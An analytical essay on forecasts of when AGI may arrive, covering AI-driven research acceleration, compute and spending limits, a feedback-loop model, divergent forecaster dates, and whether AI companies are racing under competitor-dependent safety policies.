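Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 trial by METR in which AI tools made experienced programmers less productive. In a METR survey a year later, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

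METR treated that last figure as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and that speeding up each person's work does not speed up the company by the same amount. Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, far short of twelve times.

### Abilities that may be missing

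A more basic objection is that no amount of practice on tests will give today's models certain human abilities. In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main one is learning on the job. A new employee is often not much use at first, but after six months they know the clients, remember what went wrong last time and have learned their manager's preferences. A language model can read notes about all this, but it doesn't improve with experience in the same way. In October of that year Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that AGI was about a decade away, partly for this reason.

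Other sceptics point to different weaknesses in current AI models. Yann LeCun thinks that models which learn mainly from text lack an understanding of the physical world, and that AGI will need a different design. Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data. Naam points out that even the most powerful models need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing.

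Companies can get around inefficient learning in tasks that a program can practice many times. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess after four hours of training. A computer can play billions of games and determine with certainty who won each one. Much of mathematics and programming is similar, because a computer can check the answers.

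Nobody has a realistic simulator for running a hospital or negotiating a merger. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that an AI can only get good at solving problems if it has a source of those problems, and that for most of the world's problems the only source is slow, laborious contact with the world. An AI that had automated AI research would still have to learn everything else this way, waiting for patients to recover and contracts to run out. If Reed is right, AI could become superhuman at AI research years before AGI arrives.

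But claims about what language models will never do have often been wrong. LeCun's prediction about the object on the table was wrong. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra has matched people at learning ARC Prize's puzzles, at least in the more generous set-up.

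The claim about learning on the job has held up so far. Astra learns the rules of a puzzle within one session, but that is different from getting better at a job over six months. In September 2026, Naam listed learning reliably from continuing experience among the things the best models still struggled with.

Patel now sounds much less cautious about AI research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him arguing that the field resembles mathematics, where AI already excels, because researchers can check results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it works about ten times as fast and never stops. That would not teach a model to learn on the job, but a great many researchers would be working on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues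 also mention that a system with narrow abilities might find by chance a method for learning from far less data, which would turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Experiments by Kirgis and colleagues give reason to doubt the comparison with mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof, but no automatic score exists for choosing what evidence would settle a question, and their agents failed at this. By contrast, in Autoresearch, an experiment Karpathy published in 2026, an agent repeatedly adjusts the training code of a small model to improve a single number. AI does best at this kind of task.

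### Chips, power and money

Even if today's methods could lead to AGI, companies might become unable to keep scaling them up. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A company can devote a larger share of its chips to training for a while, but that share can't grow forever, and the company also needs many chips for experiments and customers.

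The size of the world economy limits how long spending on AI can keep growing rapidly. For example, if the industry spent a hypothetical $1 trillion in one year and tripled that every year afterwards, it would be spending more than the world's entire economic output in less than five years. Investment therefore has to slow well before that point unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The economist Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this running out of GDP. Local opposition is another limit, and led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

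Each unit of progress can also become more expensive. The Noahpinion article reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find this in AI companies' research spending, even though progress has sped up. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related argument about reasoning models. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but when a model does better because it thinks for longer, someone must pay for the extra thinking every time. An AI that could do a year of a person's work might then cost more than employing the person.

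The usual reply to Ord's argument is that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of matching older models' scores drops many times over in a year. Training also gets cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. So Ord's argument is a stronger reason to expect the first AI at a given level to be expensive than to expect that level to still be expensive a year or two later.

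Better algorithms might not make up for a shortage of chips. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham's paper discusses, finds that recent algorithmic progress has mainly benefited the largest training runs. In the extreme case, a new algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough computing power to use it, so if the number of chips stopped growing, new algorithms would soon stop helping too.

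METR looked for limits of this kind at Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR also said that it was not confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. The limits Halperin describes would take effect later than that anyway. They support the view, which Todd also holds, that progress will slow if AGI has not arrived by about 2030, but they are only weak evidence that AGI won't arrive before then.

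### How strong the loop has to be

AI that improves AI could get around several of these limits. People who expect AGI later reply that a feedback loop only runs away if it is strong enough. A microphone near a loudspeaker always picks up some of its own sound, but it only howls if each pass through the amplifier returns more sound than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

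loop strength = a × b × c

Here a is the return to research, meaning the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort. b is the extra research effort that comes from each additional point on Epoch's capability index, and c is the number of points gained when algorithms become *e* (about 2.7) times as efficient. AI progress can keep speeding up with no more people or chips if the product of a, b and c is above one, but not if it is below one.

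They estimate that a is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. Based on Epoch's data, c is about 6.5. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if b is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

One estimate of how close AI is to this compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, each point has raised their productivity by about 9%. The table applies the same formula to other possible gains.

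| Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.7% | 0.1 |
| 2 times | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.6 |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.0 |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because research depends on more than engineers' labour. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is to sustain itself. In this table, that corresponds to a true gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times, which is a reasonable guess for a company where experiments take time no matter how fast people write code.

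A weak feedback loop still speeds up progress. If the loop's strength is 0.6, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Each round adds less than the one before, but progress is still two and a half times what it would have been without the loop. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is therefore compatible with a loop that never causes runaway growth.

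This result is also compatible with a loop that is about to sustain itself, because the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the more recent points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the strength would already be about 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues expect b to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their paper is therefore a weaker argument for late dates than its headline result suggests.

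Whether b keeps rising depends partly on what else research needs. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost $50 each, and that AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total falls from $100 to $55. Even if that step were free, the total would still be $50. Progress would speed up briefly and then be limited by the step AI hadn't improved. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that this kind of friction grows with scale, and that adding more agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste.

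Running experiments may take longer than thinking of them, which would limit how much automated researchers could speed up AI development. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace computing power with more thinking. A million automated researchers would transform the field if this is easy, but most of them would lack the chips to do their work if it isn't. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

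Several cautious people have already had to revise their estimates. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged earlier in 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate of about 2 times is higher than Greenblatt's prediction, though its range runs from 1.3 to 3.

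METR gives some reasons why the acceleration could be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate general improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish points out that METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Naam's claim that the loop is far too weak is still defensible, but he made it in September, before METR's report, and the evidence since then has mostly gone against it.

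### From invention to use

The longest timelines are based on how slowly the wider economy changes. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt them and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, because after somebody invents a method, others have to build products with it, and then companies and their staff have to change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, and safety rules slow it further in fields such as medicine.

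Surveys of companies so far support those who expect AGI later. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by just 1.4% over the next three.

This is strong evidence that AI's effects lag behind its abilities, but it is little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. An AI that can do most cognitive work would be AGI even if every hospital refused to use it. Slow adoption delays AGI only if AGI is defined by its effect on the economy, or if AI companies need customers to make progress. They may well need customers, who provide the revenue that pays for chips and, if Reed is right, the problems a broadly capable AI has to learn from.

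Ege Erdil combined several of these arguments in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). He doubts that AI can improve itself very quickly inside a data centre while the rest of the economy stays the same, because research needs computing power and experiments as well as thought. He also expects ordinary abilities, such as acting sensibly over a long period, to be harder to automate than mathematics or code, because they took far longer to evolve. Both claims could be true even if AGI is less than decades away. AI's progress in mathematics fits the second claim, but METR's trend suggests that models are also getting better at long tasks, at least tidy ones.

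The comparison with electricity may also be misleading. Owners had to rebuild a factory around the electric motor, but an AI that could do a remote worker's whole job could use the same email account and documents. Noahpinion adds that once a technology becomes worth using, the gains in each workplace tend to come quickly. AI companies have been quick to adopt their own products. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This kind of adoption could do the most to make AGI arrive sooner.

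## Why forecasters with the same evidence give different dates

METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The report led many people to revise their timelines, but not all to the same date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast for the AI Futures Project that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz read the same report and, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of arrival that year somewhat below 50%.

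Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Anyone can enter a prediction on the website Metaculus, and its figures below are from July 2026. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2023. Among company leaders, Amodei gave his dates to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, and Tom's Guide reported those of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

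| Forecaster | Milestone | What it requires | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, Nov 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
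| Amodei, Feb 2026 | "Country of geniuses in a data center" | Intellect of a Nobel Prize winner, able to do digital work | About 50% within one to three years, 90% within ten | None stated |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI | Human-level AI | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Passes a fixed set of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 | None |
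| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Does every task better and more cheaply than workers | Median 2047 | No major disruption to science |

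The Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. The median of 2050 in the Institute's row applies only if it does, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

### What counts as arrival

Forecast dates depend on how AGI is defined. Metaculus's two dates are four years apart, though they come from much the same forecasters, and the second question requires a robot as well as a capable chatbot. The Institute's definition is demanding in a different way, since AI has to outperform a professional in the top tenth of *every* mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that did so for lawyers, programmers and accountants but not for psychotherapists would not count.

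But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is about as demanding a standard as the Institute's definition of AGI, yet his even-odds date is around twenty years earlier.

### How much AI is already helping

Much of the remaining disagreement is about the research feedback loop. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use a simple model that shows why. It predicts when the Automated Coder, the AI that could replace a company's software engineers, will arrive. Let *u* be how many times faster engineers work with AI today, and *U* the speed-up at which the milestone arrives. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, once every *d* months:

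months to wait = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the required speed-up at 20. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which gives the spring of 2028.

Two forecasters who accept the same growth rate and the same milestone can still give dates two and a half years apart if they disagree about how much AI helps today. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up factor of 4 in April 2026, and a forecast starting from that figure has the Automated Coder arriving in the autumn of 2027. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If the forecast starts from 1.04, the Automated Coder arrives in the spring of 2030.

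METR's November report seemed to settle part of this. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

Even so, the group's methods give different dates. When they extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line, they got July or September 2027. Extending the trend in employees' reported productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later date when the runs also had to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

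This also depends on METR's estimate of the total acceleration, which could be as low as a factor of 1.3. If it is that low and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.24, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year. A forecaster who thinks the low end is more likely therefore has little reason to change their date.

### Trends or base rates

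Forecasters also have to decide how much to trust a trend that has never run this far before. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each started from the group's model and adjusted its results using their own judgement. Kokotajlo hardly changed them, because three ways of setting up the model had given him similar dates. However, he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admits its members may have favoured inputs that fit what they already believed. Lifland moved his date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model's estimate was overconfident, and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

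Forecasters who put more weight on base rates give much later dates. They ask how often predictions that a technology would transform the world within three years have come true. Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on political and economic questions, where predicting little change is usually right. That habit will mislead them if a technology really is accelerating, but a forecaster who ignores base rates will expect every steep trend to continue.

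Naam trusts a different trend, the length of task that OpenAI's models complete with 80% reliability in real work. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied. Now that companies publish records of actual work, he thinks forecasters should use those records instead of extrapolating from tests.

### Track records

The large surveys have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, notes that the median date in AI Impacts' survey moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023, and that Metaculus's date had moved earlier by more than two decades since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A good forecaster should be equally likely to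 be surprised in either direction, so when a group revises its date the same way year after year, its earlier revisions were probably too small.

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which its members published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates AI research in 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The invented forecast earlier had the same gap between peak and median. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast behind the scenario, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

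By November 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecasts later, and Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, wrote that the United States had built its policy around a fantasy. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Kokotajlo then moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November he and his colleagues again forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027.

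A date that moves by years within twelve months isn't very reliable. The scenario's description of the path has held up better. In August the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The group was grading its own forecast, but it also listed misses, such as its prediction that China would by then have merged its AI projects. Lifland's forecasts are the most awkward case. In August he wrote that his old hunch of 2030 for superhuman coders looked better than his old model's estimate of 2028. Three months later, his median for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher milestone went from about 2030 to 2027.

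Amodei's record is mixed too. In 2023 he told Patel that within about three years, someone might talk to an AI for an hour and be unable to tell it from a well-educated person. Patel agrees that he was right, but Patel had also expected such an AI to automate large parts of office work, which it had not done. Amodei's more ambitious claim, that powerful AI might come in 2026 or 2027, has held up less well. By February 2026 he was guessing that it could come as late as early 2029.

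### Do executives name early dates because it pays?

Investors will pay more for a company close to AGI than for one that may reach it in the 2040s, which gives developers a reason to predict early dates. ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when it invited METR in. Hassabis estimated five to ten years in December 2025 and two or three in 2026. He acknowledges that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously. Marcus calls AI 2027, a forecast by outsiders, practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic.

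Self-interest may well lead executives to give earlier dates, but people with nothing to sell also believe that AGI could come within a decade. Some of them do give later dates than the executives. Before METR's report, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of Anthropic's official prediction coming true at about 6%. Yet its author, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, still thought AI that powerful was more likely than not within ten years. The AI Futures Project now gives earlier dates than Amodei did in February, even though it calls for a pause that would cost the companies money.

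But these outsiders are not very independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community of non-profits and cites critics who doubt that METR can check a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates, so several forecasters who moved their forecasts to 2027 that month were reacting largely to one heavily redacted document.

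Anthropic's own documents had given lower figures than METR did, which counts against the suspicion that the company was exaggerating. Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times from the document for Claude Opus 5.5, and Infobae reports 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 times because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Another test is how companies spend their money. Patel argued to Amodei that someone who expected a country of geniuses within three years should buy all the computing power they could get. Human wages total about $50 trillion a year, so even a few trillion dollars' worth of chips would be a bargain.

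Amodei replied that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing tenfold annually. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so to serve that demand he would have to commit to $1 trillion a year of computing power long before the customers appeared. If revenue reached only $800 billion, or the growth came a year late, Anthropic would go bankrupt. He was confident about the technology but thought trillions in revenue might take another one or two years to follow, or conceivably five.

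This is a reasonable answer for someone who holds Amodei's stated beliefs. Someone who sees even odds of AGI by early 2029 shouldn't stake the company on 2027, because a small delay would ruin it, while a cautious order would still leave it with a large business. Patel replied, correctly, that the same purchases would also suit someone who thought AGI was ten years away. Anthropic's spending rules out certainty about an early date, but we can't tell from it whether Amodei's forecast is a sincere hunch or a sales pitch.

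### When the inputs slow down

Forecasters also disagree about what happens if AGI has not arrived by about 2030, when companies may no longer be able to multiply their spending every year. Slower spending growth could make AGI much less likely to arrive in any given year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training has a 10% chance of producing AGI. If that computing power grows fivefold a year, each year covers about 0.7 of a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7), so the chance is about 7% a year. If it grows only 1.5-fold a year, each year covers about 0.18 of a tenfold increase, and the chance falls below 2%.

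The table starts at the beginning of 2027. In the middle column, growth drops from fivefold to 1.5-fold after 2030.

| By the end of | Growth slows after 2030 | Growth never slows |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 26% | 26% |
| 2035 | 32% | 48% |
| 2040 | 38% | 64% |
| 2050 | 49% | 83% |

The forecaster who assumes the slowdown puts about a quarter of the probability within four years and spreads the next quarter over more than twenty. That forecaster's median is 2052, while the median of the forecaster who assumes no slowdown is 2036, although the two agree completely about this decade. If each gave only a single date, they would appear to disagree seriously about how close AGI is.

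The odds may differ from one tenfold increase to the next. Somebody who thinks today's methods are nearly sufficient might give each increase a 30% chance of producing AGI. That makes AGI by the end of 2030 about 63% likely, and the later slowdown matters much less. Better algorithms could also make up for some of the missing chips, and automated research might keep progress going.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

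How fast training compute grows is partly a choice. In the same illustration, if every company limited itself to 1.5-fold growth from the start of 2027, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would fall from 26% to 7%. Forecasters therefore have to make an assumption about how fast companies will choose to increase compute.

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documents implied that its members allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some members were assuming there would be none. The group then decided that all its forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus sets no such condition, so its forecasters should also allow for wars, new laws and agreements to hold back development.

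Two forecasts can look further apart than they are if one assumes full-speed development and the other allows for a slowdown. Someone might see a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 if everyone goes at full speed, but also a 30% chance that governments or companies will slow development enough to prevent it. They could tell one interviewer that it will probably happen by then, assuming full speed, and tell another that it probably won't, because their overall forecast is 42%.

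Competition therefore brings AGI closer, because companies that fear losing to a rival buy more chips and use more of them for research. As AGI gets closer, they fear losing even more. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, an Anthropic researcher, personally expects broadly superhuman AI in about 1.3 years, around the end of 2027. He also wants companies to slow their research to a quarter of its current pace. If progress slowed in proportion, his 1.3 years would become 5.2, and his date would move to late 2031 without any change in his view of the technology.

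## Whether the companies are racing each other

By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, AI companies are racing only if they are acting mainly to reach AGI first. Fear of rivals isn't enough to show this, because firms in any fast-growing industry fear their rivals. Outsiders can look for four signs of the motive to be first: the companies share a goal, they react to each other's moves, they give up safety or profit for speed, and the winner would get a prize that the runner-up can't have.

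Ordinary competition produces some of the same signs as a race. Supermarkets react to each other's prices every week, and new companies often lose money for years in order to grow. Evidence of a race therefore has to fit a race better than it fits ordinary competition for customers, staff and capital.

### Do they share a goal?

OpenAI's founders cared about who would build AGI first long before they had a product. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Two years later, Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk worried Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". These emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with a careful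 rival that came close to AGI first.

The goal is harder to identify now. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) is sure there is a race but gives several possible goals: AGI, recursive self-improvement, talent, the best models, or just the best test scores. Only the first two could have a finish line, since a company can always hire more people or build a better model.

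OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is the clearest goal of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These limits would keep every company from reaching one of the two possible finishes. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic should rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI before democracies do.

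Other large companies seem content to follow. Siegler notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. This is easier for them to say because the two companies own large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they still build their own models. Even so, their position would be odd if they expected the winner to dominate everyone else.

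The term "AGI" also helps companies raise money, because it implies a market as large as the whole economy. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system able to generate about $100 billion in profit. AGI in that sense is a profit target, and rivals could reach it a year after the first company does.

### Alarms, messages and launch dates

The companies react to one another. Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it feared for its search business. Three years later, Altman declared one at OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3 Pro. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising.

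Court cases have revealed more of these reactions. In 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in an email that the company was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. In October 2023 Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, told a colleague that their goal had to be GPT-4 and that Meta needed to learn how to "win this race".

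Al-Dahle used the word, but his stated goal was a model that OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Scott was worried partly because Google's autocomplete in Gmail had become so good. Altman's memo was about keeping ChatGPT's users. A company that feared losing customers would react in all of these ways, and only the emails between OpenAI's founders discuss what happens if the wrong person gets to AGI.

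Shared launch dates are weaker evidence of a race than they seem. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day in August 2025 and again in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI's table of models includes nine launch days for each company between the August launches and early June 2026. All nine of OpenAI's were Tuesdays or Thursdays, as were six of Anthropic's. If the companies had picked their launch days independently, they would still have had about a one in nine chance of launching on the same day at least twice.

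Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Altman sounded the alarm about two weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have started training GPT-5.2 before the alarm, but the alarm may have influenced the release date.

If the companies are racing, we would also expect them to try to slow each other down. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Many software companies have similar terms.

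### Spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres and their equipment. Executives at two of them have given very different reasons for the spending.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in 2024 that spending too little was a much greater risk than spending too much, because Google could use any spare data centres for its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta might misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that it would be worse to build too slowly and be out of position when superintelligence arrived. Zuckerberg's reason is much better evidence of a race, because it depends on a particular technology arriving at a particular time, while Pichai's would make sense even if AGI were impossible.

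We can't tell from the totals alone which reason matters more. Amazon and Microsoft are among the largest spenders, but their chief executives are the two who are comfortable with other companies leading the frontier. Both companies rent computing power to other businesses, including AI developers, so they can profit from new data centres whoever builds the best model.

Amodei's refusal to risk bankruptcy by buying too many chips also counts against the idea that Anthropic puts speed above everything else. Someone who expected the runner-up to lose everything should be more willing to take that risk, since coming second would be as bad as going bankrupt.

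### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have written into their safety policies that what they do may depend on what other developers do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which safeguards the company requires before it releases a dangerous model. A model has "High" capability if, for example, it could help someone who has basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

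The framework also covers what happens if another developer releases a model this dangerous without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can lower its requirements only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI announces it publicly. Finally, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it.

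The reasoning is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out the conditions.

The last condition only slightly limits how far standards can fall. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, OpenAI's stood at 80, and a rival released a model with safeguards at 30. OpenAI could then lower its own to 31. If every other developer had the same rule, the least careful company could set the standard for the whole industry. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, so the clause may change.

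PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide measures, Anthropic writes, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

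The two lists differ most for AI that could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks any developer of such a system should make a strong argument that even the best state-backed hackers could not steal it and cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish reports on the risks, but it does not guarantee how safe the result would be.

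Anthropic calls the reason a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. But Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected competitors to make keeping it harmful.

Anthropic had another reason besides competition to change its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. It also promises to follow some of the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant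 developers are doing so too.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, which will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. A promise to stop only if others stop can help companies coordinate, but a company's promise to stop alone is worth little if it withdraws the promise once keeping it seems likely to hurt its interests.

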